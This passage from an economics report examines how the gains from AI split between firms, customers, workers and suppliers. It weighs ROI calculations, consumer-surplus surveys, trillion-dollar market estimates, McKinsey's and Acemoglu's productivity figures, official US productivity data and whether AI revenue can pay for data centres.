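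The first adopter's ROI now depends on what its current profit is compared with. Its profit is the same as before anyone had the tool, so a finance director who compares the two years will calculate an ROI of zero. But if the firm gave up the tool today, it would make units for $10 and sell them for $9. Compared with that, the tool saves $1.25 for every 25 cents spent, an ROI of 400 percent, so the firm should keep paying for it.

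Here the firms pass the full $1 saving on to customers because they compete fiercely and sell identical products. A firm with no rivals, facing a straight-line demand curve, would lower its price by only 50 cents.

There is some early evidence that companies pass savings from AI on to customers. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, Highfill and Samuels found that heavier use of AI was associated with lower prices, and that this was partly related to lower labour and materials costs. The association doesn't show that AI caused the lower prices. According to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026), David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, thought it unlikely in April 2026 that most companies had saved much with the newest models, and even less likely that they had passed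 savings on.

Some customers have demanded a share of the savings from AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) describes how KPMG International, which coordinates a global network of accounting firms, threatened to replace its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, unless it cut its fee. The fee fell by 14 percent, from $416,000 to $357,000. KPMG had also argued that its accounts were simple and that the auditor already knew them well, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to AI. Few clients know as much about auditors' costs as KPMG does. In the European market, average audit fees had risen in every country but one over the previous year, while accounting firms were spending heavily on AI.

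### Sales taken from rivals

Pass-through moves a gain from one group to another without reducing the total. In business stealing, a firm gains by taking sales from its rivals, so its gain is not a gain to the market as a whole.

In Forrester's model of Copilot, profit on extra sales makes up about 40 percent of the benefits. If rivals would otherwise have won all those contracts at the same margin, none of that profit is a gain to the market as a whole. Excluding it reduces the three-year benefits from $36.8 million to $22.0 million. Costs stay at $17.1 million, so ROI falls from 116 percent to about 29 percent.

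The payback period more than doubles, as the yearly figures show in millions of dollars.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits without extra sales | 0 | 3.87 | 8.45 |
| Costs | 1.87 | 4.07 | 5.92 |
| Net benefit | −1.87 | −0.19 | 2.53 |
| Running total | −1.87 | −2.06 | 0.47 |

The firm breaks even about four-fifths of the way through the second year, after about 22 months instead of 10.

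The 29 percent is an outer bound on the correction for business stealing, because some of the extra sales would be new demand. If Copilot helps a salesperson find a client who would otherwise have bought nothing, no rival loses a contract, and the client presumably gains. Even a contract taken from a rival can create value if the client gets a more suitable product. The calculation also includes the full cost of licences and training for sales, marketing and service staff, who make up about a third of the users, but counts no benefit from their use of Copilot.

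Separating the sources of the extra revenue might give a more realistic figure. Winning more bids and keeping more customers mostly takes business from competitors, but finding more sales opportunities may bring in new buyers. Counting only the profit from those extra opportunities gives an ROI of about 64 percent and a payback period of about 14 months. It isn't possible to tell from Forrester's evidence how much of the extra revenue comes from new demand.

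Even a very good experiment inside one firm may not show who keeps the gains. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 percent, though the comparison group had no live help at all. Better handling of searches and AI-written product descriptions raised sales by roughly 2 to 3 percent, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Together, the successful uses brought in about $5 more per customer per year.

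More visitors bought something, but the average buyer spent about as much as before. Buyers didn't return more goods or give lower ratings, so the AI doesn't seem to have led them to buy things they regretted. Some may have bought things they could not otherwise have found, while others may have bought from this retailer instead of another. Fang and colleagues note that the gains could shrink if the whole industry adopted the technology and competition intensified.

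In one of the experiments, the sellers' gain was closer to a pure transfer. AI helped sellers contest chargebacks, in which a customer's bank reverses a payment, and their success rate rose by 15 percent. The customer or the bank doesn't get back the money a seller keeps in such a dispute. The market gains only to the extent that better-argued cases discourage false claims or reduce the cost of settling them.

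### How much innovators keep

Competition also limits what the inventors of a technology earn from it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the share of innovation's value that innovators keep as profit above the normal return on capital. He compared productivity growth with prices and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. Nearly all the gains went into lower prices. If innovators had kept most of them, profits would have risen strongly whenever productivity did.

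Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and judged that this profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as others caught up. For an innovation worth $100 a year to society forever, the innovator's first-year profit would be $7. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the present values are:

Innovator: $7 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) = $23

Society: $100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000

The innovator keeps 2.3 percent of the value in this example, and Nordhaus's estimate was 2.2 percent. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate as around 3 percent.

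The estimate is an average over half a century, so it does not show that some innovators became very rich and others lost everything. It also attributes measured productivity growth to innovation, although other things affect productivity too. The rate at which profits shrink is partly a judgement. If they shrank by 10 percent a year instead of 20, the share in the example would rise to 3.5 percent.

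An innovator can earn a good return while keeping only a small share of an innovation's value. If an innovation costs $1 million to develop and is worth $100 million to society, an innovator who keeps 2.2 percent of that value earns $2.2 million, an ROI of 120 percent.

### What Americans would accept to give up AI

Many people use chatbots without paying, so sales figures leave out much of the chatbots' value. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. An extract in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) compares this with the roughly $7 billion of American revenue that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google made from generative AI.

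Brynjolfsson, Collis and their co-authors repeated the exercise with larger totals. They asked generative AI users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no, which is easier than naming a price. The share who refuse at each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it, up to $500, gives the average amount users would accept.

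| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average amount per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median amount per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average amount multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. There is no need to subtract what people pay for a tool, because they stop paying when they give it up. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that respondents should already take that saving into account. If a subscription is worth $30 to its owner and costs $20, the owner should accept $10 to give it up. Nguyen's update puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average amount had fallen slightly.

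These totals depend heavily on a few enthusiasts. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but 12 percent refused even $500. Those refusals, counted as $500 each, make up about $60 of the $124.50 average. If half of those who refused would actually have accepted $50, the total would fall from $172 billion to about $135 billion. If all of them would have needed $1,000, it would rise to about $255 billion.

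The choice was hypothetical, so respondents gave up no money by refusing $500. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The researchers consider the higher amount appropriate for tools that people already have, but it shouldn't be mistaken for what they could be charged. Taken literally, the answers imply that nearly 14 million Americans would pay $500 a month if they had no alternative, which would bring in $83 billion a year. Only about a quarter of respondents had any paid subscription, including those whose employer paid.

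Adding the surplus to firms' returns could also count some gains twice, because almost half of respondents used AI for their jobs. For example, an employee might want $100 to give up AI because work would take longer without it, while the employer has already counted the same hours in its ROI.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. People may forget about AI built into search engines and other services, and losing access for a year could be more than 12 times as bad as losing it for a month. On balance, the surveys are good evidence that users gain billions of dollars a year, but they aren't good enough to choose between $135 billion and $255 billion.

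Caoui (2025) estimated consumer surplus from people's choices rather than from survey answers about money. People compared replies from randomly paired language models, and their preferences implied that consumer surplus per user rose by 38 to 54 percent, or $37 to $53 a month, between 2024 and 2025. Both ends of that range imply a starting value of about $98 a month, the same as the survey average, so the dollar amounts are probably not an independent check on the surveys. The percentages are still useful separate evidence of improvement.

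Users seem to gain far more than sellers earn. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare their $172 billion estimate of users' gains with sellers' worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, which is based on a forecast by the research firm Gartner. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and revenue is not profit. If a seller spends more on computing than it charges, its investors pay for part of its customers' gains.

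### Costs to others and the power of suppliers

Most of the gap so far has come from gains that go to customers instead of firms. A firm's ROI can also exceed the value to the market because other people bear some of the costs. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) finds evidence consistent with firms using generative AI to attack rivals in reviews. A convincing false complaint costs almost nothing to write and may bring in customers, so its private return could be very high. The rival loses those sales, and customers may choose a worse business.

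Part of what firms save on labour is also a transfer, in this case from workers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment records from American firms and found that those most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of online freelance work with 3 cents of spending on AI. If the AI's work was just as good, the buyer gained 97 cents. But if the freelancer could earn only 60 cents in the same time elsewhere, the freelancer lost 40 cents, and the combined gain was 57 cents.

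Freelancers who use AI may not escape this pressure. In interviews for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), freelancers in Bangladesh said AI made them more productive. But clients could argue for lower prices by saying AI could do the work, whether or not it could do it well. Each freelancer might demand a lot of money to give up AI while competitors kept it, yet lose little if everyone gave it up. Surveys that ask about one person's access can't distinguish these cases. The interviews can't show how much AI has lowered prices in general, and the paper presents the idea as something to test.

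Layoffs could also reduce other firms' sales. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which businesses share a local market and laid-off workers don't immediately replace their lost earnings there. Each business that automates reduces the others' sales. Under some conditions, all the businesses would earn more if they all kept their teams, but once they have automated, none could profitably rebuild its team alone. Profits would fall because customers have lower incomes, rather than because prices fall, as in the example of the ten firms. The model shows that this could happen, but doesn't establish that it is happening in any town.

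Some of AI's costs fall on people with no connection to the firm using it. Axios reports that American households paid 4.6 percent more for electricity in March 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of data centres. A firm's AI bill covers the electricity its own tasks use but not the higher prices other customers pay. Part of that increase is a transfer to electricity producers, and the rest reflects the cost of generating and delivering more power.

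Suppliers of AI may eventually keep more of the gain. In the example of the ten firms, the tool saved $1.25 per unit and cost 25 cents. If a single company controlled the technology, it could raise its fee to almost $1.25. Unit costs and the price would then return to nearly $10. The supplier would collect about $1.25 million a year instead of $275,000, while the ten firms and their customers would be hardly better off than before the tool existed. The market-level value would still be large, but the supplier would keep almost all of it.

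*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* warns of this kind of dependence on a few providers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI encourages concentration but also helps new firms challenge established ones. For now, users seem to find the main chatbots fairly interchangeable. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access to AI, and people who used several tools didn't value it significantly more than those who used one. As long as users see the chatbots this way, a supplier that raised its price sharply would lose customers to the others.

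## Trillion-dollar market estimates and measured productivity

Investors who want to know how much AI suppliers could eventually earn hear figures in the tens of trillions of dollars a year. Many of these confuse three quantities: the wage bill for the tasks AI could do, the value the economy would gain each year if AI did them, and the revenue AI suppliers could collect. For the same work, the wage bill can easily be 20 times the revenue.

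### From a wage bill to revenue

Suppose a country pays its office workers $1 trillion a year, and AI could do 40 percent of their work.

| Step | Assumption | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of all office workers | | $1,000 billion |
| Wage bill of the tasks AI could do | 40% of their work | $400 billion |
| Wage bill of the tasks employers give to AI | Half of those tasks | $200 billion |
| Labour cost saved | 40%, since people still write instructions and check results | $80 billion |
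| Sellers' revenue | 25% of the saving | $20 billion |

Sellers collect $20 billion and buyers keep the other $60 billion of the saving. If sellers spend $12 billion on computers and electricity, they make a profit of $8 billion, and the market-level value is $68 billion.

That value depends on the workers producing as much elsewhere in the time AI frees. If employers dismissed them and they found no other work, they would lose $80 billion in pay, and the country as a whole would be $12 billion worse off.

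It is much harder to forecast how many tasks employers will give to AI, how much they will save, and what share of the saving will go to AI sellers than to forecast the wage bill for the tasks AI could do. With a wage bill of $400 billion, if employers give AI a quarter of the work, save 20 percent on it and pay sellers a tenth of the saving, the sellers' revenue is only $2 billion.

### Addressable markets of $30 trillion

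Some investors now use wages to estimate a product's addressable market, which is supposed to measure revenue. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, wrote that the company had reportedly started from all the work that AI models could do, rather than from software sales. Alex Brunicki, a venture-capital investor, told her that if a product does a job from start to finish, its market is arguably the labour market for that job.

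Nolan puts world output at $120 trillion a year. If about half of that goes to workers, $30 trillion is about half of all pay worldwide. AI sellers could collect that much only if employers paid them as much as they now pay their staff, in which case employers would save nothing by switching to AI. On a wage bill of $30 trillion, sellers would earn $1.5 trillion in revenue using the ratios in the table above, or $150 billion using the lower assumptions. Anthropic reportedly hopes for close to $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1 percent of its addressable market.

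Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the $30 trillion figure as a mission statement and to build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products. He worries more about small investors, who may take it literally. He also points out that specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems could take much of the market.

SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, put its addressable market at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia, when it filed to sell shares in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that $26.5 trillion of this was for AI. The largest item was $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", meaning software for businesses.

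Analysts disagree about where the $22.7 trillion came from. *Counting Down to the SpaceX Launch*, by the investment firm LPL, likens SpaceX's projections to the estimated total market for knowledge work. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* traces the number to a report on the digital economy by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The second explanation is more convincing because SpaceX lists that report, which contains the same number, among its sources.

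If so, the item includes everything from online shopping to card payments, most of which no AI seller could collect. SpaceX also counts some revenue twice, because the digital economy already includes telecommunications and online advertising, which it added separately at $1.6 trillion and $600 billion. Cape Fear Advisors cite forecasts of $1.1 to $1.4 trillion for the whole business software market in 2030.

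Cape Fear Advisors reconstructs the $760 billion for consumer subscriptions as 5.5 billion people each paying just under $12 a month. That would require everyone aged 10 or over outside China and Russia to subscribe, including people who now use chatbots for free. The 2030 forecasts that Cape Fear Advisors cites range from $40 billion to $75 billion.

Uber made a similar estimate in 2019, when it valued its market at $6 trillion by counting nearly all travel by car and public transport. Its revenue in 2024 was $44 billion, about 0.7 percent of that estimate. Uber was large and profitable by then, so a tiny share of an addressable market can still be a good business, but the estimate would not have helped anyone predict Uber's revenue.

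### McKinsey's $2.6 to $4.4 trillion

McKinsey's best-known figure measures value rather than wages or revenue. Chui, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The economic potential of generative AI*, listed 63 uses of the technology in 16 business functions, such as marketing and customer service. For each use they estimated how much a firm could gain, largely as a share of what it spends on the function, and then scaled this up to the world economy:

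Yearly value = spending on the function × share of that spending saved

*The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, a 2023 McKinsey report, estimates that 63 uses of the technology would be worth $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year, with about three-quarters of that in customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. It puts the gain at 30 to 45 percent of current costs in customer service, 20 to 45 percent in software engineering, and 5 to 15 percent in marketing. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on customer service, for example, the gain there would be $300 to $450 billion.

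Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, quotes a much larger estimate from the same McKinsey report, $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year. Of that, $11.0 to $17.7 trillion is for older kinds of AI and data analysis. The rest is for generative AI, including time saved in jobs outside the 63 uses.

McKinsey's customer-service percentages look high compared with the evidence from firms. A productivity gain like the one in the American call-centre study cuts the hours needed by 13 percent, and the gain at Alibaba was far smaller. Using 13 percent instead would reduce McKinsey's estimate by between half and three-quarters, although systems that answer customers without a human agent could save more.

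McKinsey's estimate also has no date. It is what the technology could be worth once firms everywhere used it in these ways. When Chui and colleagues allowed for the time adoption takes, they estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth until 2040. World output was about $100 trillion at the time of the report, so $2.6 to $4.4 trillion was roughly 2.6 to 4.4 percent of it. That would be a large gain, but countries often grow by as much in a year or two.

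### Acemoglu's 0.7 percent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much lower number with a simple formula. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI as follows:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how improvements in one part of an economy affect the whole. Suppose the economy spends $100 on labour and capital, including $4.60 on tasks that AI makes 14.4 percent cheaper. This saves 66 cents, so the economy can produce the same output with 0.66 percent less labour and capital. Its output per unit of labour and capital therefore rises by about 0.66 percent.

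| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% of the economy | Ratings of what language models could help with |
| Share profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 19.9% × 23% |
| Labour cost saved per task | 27% | Average of a writing experiment and the call-centre study |
| Labour's share of total cost | About 53% | Industry accounts |
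| Total cost saved per task | 14.4% | 27% × about 53% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

In a column in Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put the productivity gain from AI at about 0.06 percent a year. An earlier draft, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put it at 0.71 percent over ten years. The estimate fell below 0.55 percent once he allowed for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and success is hard to measure. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because firms also invest in AI, and he suggested 1 to 1.5 percent in his column *Don't Believe the AI Hype*.

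The 23 percent figure lowers the result more than any other input. It comes from research on whether firms would save money by building image-recognition systems for particular tasks, such as inspecting food in a bakery. Many of these systems would cost more than they save because a single business, such as one bakery, does too little of the task. Adapting a general language model to a new task takes much less work, so the figure may be far too low for tasks such as drafting letters or writing code.

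Without that input, the formula gives 19.9 percent × 14.4 percent, or 2.9 percent, which is within McKinsey's range when that range is expressed as a share of world output. The match is partly luck, since the two studies differ in method and in the countries they cover. Still, most of the apparent conflict arises because Acemoglu estimates what will be profitable within ten years, while McKinsey estimates what is possible.

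Some of the assumptions behind Acemoglu's estimate are optimistic. The formula assumes that the economy puts all the labour AI frees to equally valuable use, as a business case does when it assumes a recapture rate of 100 percent. It also leaves out the cost of reorganising work.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings and court dates. If a case takes 2 hours of drafting and 8 hours of other work, halving the drafting time saves 1 of the 10 hours. Halving it again saves only half an hour, because drafting is now a smaller part of the job. An analyst who kept using drafting's original share of the work would overstate the second gain.

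### Replies to Acemoglu

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs from the research literature. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's result. AI would produce the median gain if, for example, it affected 40 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 17 percent. They also made an estimate by comparing AI with electricity and with the computers of the 1990s, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This second estimate assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, and the two sides disagree about that.

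*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) uses records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude rather than experiments. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long the task in each of 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional with and without its help. The typical time saving was about 80 percent. They combined the savings using Acemoglu's method and estimated that models of that time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade. The equivalent increase in TFP growth is about 1.1 points a year, which is smaller because labour is only part of total cost.

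In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted the estimate to account for tasks Claude had failed, which lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. A failed attempt wastes time because the user must then do the task by hand. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 20 with Claude, and Claude succeeds two times in three. Over three attempts, the two successes save 80 minutes each and the failure adds 20, so the average saving is about 47 minutes instead of 80.

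Even after this correction, the estimate is probably too high for the technology it describes. Claude estimated the time from the text of a conversation, so the estimate leaves out any time the user spent checking the answer afterwards. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well.

The 80 percent time saving on some tasks is compatible with Danish workers' reports that chatbots saved them only 2.8 percent of their hours. If those tasks take up 3.5 percent of the working week, cutting their time by 80 percent saves 2.8 percent of total hours. The disagreement is then mostly about how many tasks people will eventually use AI for, and much less about how fast AI does them.

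Other critics object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay from an online forum, describes four ways AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu's estimate includes two of them, AI taking over some tasks and AI helping people with others. It leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, and entirely new tasks and products. A similar formula applied to electric motors in 1900 would have included cheaper power for existing factories but not the refrigerator. Acemoglu discusses new tasks in his paper but argues that some will be harmful, such as better ways of manipulating people online.

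AI could raise productivity even more by speeding up research. Suppose discoveries raise TFP by 1 percent a year, and AI makes researchers 20 percent more productive, so that growth becomes 1.2 percent. After ten years, TFP is 2 percent higher than it would have been without AI, which is three times Acemoglu's estimate, and the gap keeps widening. AI companies are counting on a much stronger version of this effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI develop better AI.

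AI's effect on research may take time to show up in productivity statistics, because a new drug needs trials and a new material needs a factory, and those steps may not get much faster. A ten-year estimate that leaves out this effect could therefore be nearly right for the first few years but badly wrong by the end.

### Which inputs have changed by 2026?

The evidence behind Acemoglu's inputs comes from 2023 or earlier, when AI mostly meant chatbots that answered one question at a time. The table below replaces his inputs with higher, purely illustrative values.

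| Assumption | Tasks affected | Saving per task | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| AI could help with 40% of the economy's tasks | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 80% of exposed tasks are profitable | 15.9% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| AI saves 50% of labour cost per task | 4.6% | 26.7% | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 32% | 26.7% | 8.5% |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so three changes that each look moderate raise the result almost thirteenfold. Competent economists can therefore use the same formula and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

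Exposure has clearly risen. The original ratings measured whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and agents can now do long jobs that no chatbot could have attempted in 2023, such as translating half a million lines of code.

The share of tasks worth automating has probably changed the most, because computing has become much cheaper. Cape Fear Advisors report that renting an H100, a standard AI chip, cost about $8 an hour in early 2023 and $3.33 by the end of 2025. The cost of running agents offsets some of that saving, but buyers can now choose a cheap model for simple work.

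The saving per task is harder to update. METR's second experiment suggests that coding tools which slowed experienced developers in early 2025 were speeding up at least some of them later that year. Coding is an unusually favourable case, though, because code can often be tested automatically. For most office work, no experiment with current tools is good enough to replace the 27 percent figure. Together, these changes make 0.7 percent look too low for the decade, but they don't establish 8.5 percent.

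### What the official figures show

American labour productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The annual rate is the quarter's actual growth, about 1.2 percent, compounded over four quarters.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity per year |
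|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, 0.8 percentage points faster than in the previous business cycle. But nearly half of the period since late 2019 came before ChatGPT, and 2.3 percent is close to the average since 1947. The slow growth of the 2010s needs explaining at least as much as the faster growth since then.

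Quarterly figures are also too unsteady to settle the question. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter, 3.6 percent, a month earlier. For the year to that quarter, the first estimate in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* was 0.3 points lower than the revised one. Acemoglu's effect of less than 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect in data that can be revised by 0.3 points in a month. An effect as large as Anthropic's estimate would be detectable if it lasted several years. Growth of 2.4 percent is roughly consistent with AI having added a full point to the pace of the 2010s, but also with productivity growth having returned to its long-run average.

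The best-known attempt to isolate AI's contribution, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), uses workers' own estimates of the time they save. It found that generative AI was saving about 1.6 percent of all working hours in the United States, which could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared. That is consistent with measured productivity, which by the middle of 2025 had risen about 1.9 percentage points more than its pre-pandemic trend. The match is weak evidence, though, because the calculation assumes that workers reported their time savings accurately and used the saved time productively.

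Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported a much smaller effect. On average, they said AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. If that were right for the United States, AI would account for about 4 percent of the latest year's productivity growth. Executives may miss small gains, and a productivity J-curve would delay large ones, but their answers don't support attributing most of that growth to AI.

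Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone gets useful work out of them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, software and similar equipment accounted for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This figure measures spending rather than gains from using AI, though commentators often cite it as evidence that AI is transforming the economy. It also overstates AI's contribution to growth, because the category includes ordinary software and because the United States imports much of the equipment.

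Workers received little of the latest gain in productivity. Hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation over the year, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Workers' share of output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect this if firms were using AI to save labour and keeping the proceeds, but the share was falling long before AI was in common use.

### Can revenue pay for the data centres?

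Most estimates of what AI suppliers must earn start from the cost of data centres. Bain & Company (2025), in *Technology Report 2025*, expected the industry to need about $500 billion of new investment a year by 2030 to meet demand. At the ratio of investment to sales that cloud-computing companies can sustain, roughly one to four, this requires:

$500 billion ÷ 0.25 = $2 trillion of revenue a year

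Bain could account for only about $1.2 trillion, even if firms moved all their computing to the cloud and spent their savings from AI on more AI. That left a gap of $800 billion.

Two months later, JPMorgan analysts published a figure of about $650 billion a year, less than a third of Bain's. They calculated the revenue that would give investors a 10 percent return on the spending they forecast up to 2030, whereas Bain calculated the revenue that would make that pace of spending normal for the industry. A company can earn an acceptable return on data centres it has already built without earning enough to keep building at the same rate.

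Both answers depend on the price of computing. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost of a new AI data centre at $30 to $40 billion per gigawatt of power. One gigawatt runs about 770,000 H100 chips, by their figure of 1.3 kilowatts each. The example below assumes a cost of $35 billion, running costs of $3 billion a year, and customers renting the chips 80 percent of the time.

| Rental price per chip | Yearly revenue | After running costs | Payback |
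|---|---|---|---|
| $3.33 an hour | $18.0 billion | $15.0 billion | 2.3 years |
| $1.75 an hour | $9.4 billion | $6.4 billion | 5.4 years |

Cape Fear Advisors project the lower price for 2030. At that price, the owner would recover the outlay at about the time the chips, which make up most of the cost, might need replacing. Prices won't fall all at once, so an owner who builds now will probably end up between the two rows. An owner whose chips stand idle half the time will do worse than either row shows.

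Anthropic and OpenAI are still far from these totals. Mowshowitz gives an early figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up about 45 percent in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Sacra notes that the company added full accounts for the quarter to its prospectus on November 2. They show revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so the profit in the early figures depended on excluding some costs. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter.

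| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter × 4 | $68 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter × 4 | $40 billion |
| Both companies | $108 billion |
| Revenue needed, JPMorgan | $650 billion |
| Revenue needed, Bain, by 2030 | $2,000 billion |

The two companies' combined revenue would have to grow by 57 percent a year to reach $650 billion by late 2030, or double every year to reach $2 trillion. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, so the two companies won't have to reach these totals alone. Anthropic grew by most of that 57 percent in the third quarter alone, but few companies have sustained such rates from so high a base.

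Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four produces a forecast, because it assumes revenue won't fall. Anthropic's revenue over the full year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, roughly half the annualised amount, going by Sacra's figures for its large customers. Its computing commitments extend much further ahead. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, or almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic could not pay for them if its sales stopped growing.

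Adding up the revenue of every company in the AI industry would overstate what final users pay, which is the only money that can ultimately repay the industry's investment. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That money comes from Anthropic's customers and investors, counts as revenue at SpaceX, and may count again at the company that sold SpaceX its chips.

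### Why revenue doesn't measure value

Revenue from AI can exceed its market-level value, for example when employees run agents just to climb a leaderboard or when firms use AI only to take customers from one another. But value probably exceeds revenue more often, because users get consumer surplus that is not counted in sellers' revenue or GDP.

Revenue can fall while value rises. Suppose AI companies charge $10 per task and users buy 10 billion tasks a year. Competition then cuts the price to $2, and use rises to 40 billion tasks. Revenue falls from $100 billion to $80 billion. Users save $8 on each of the original tasks, or $80 billion, and gain an average of about $4 on each of the 30 billion new ones, or $120 billion. In total, users are $200 billion better off, although data centre owners may lose money.

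A falling price also shrinks an addressable market. SpaceX included $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure in its estimate and, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction, used the 2025 rental price of chips. At the price Cape Fear projects for 2030, the same amount of computing would bring sellers about half as much revenue, though it would do just as much work for the people renting it.
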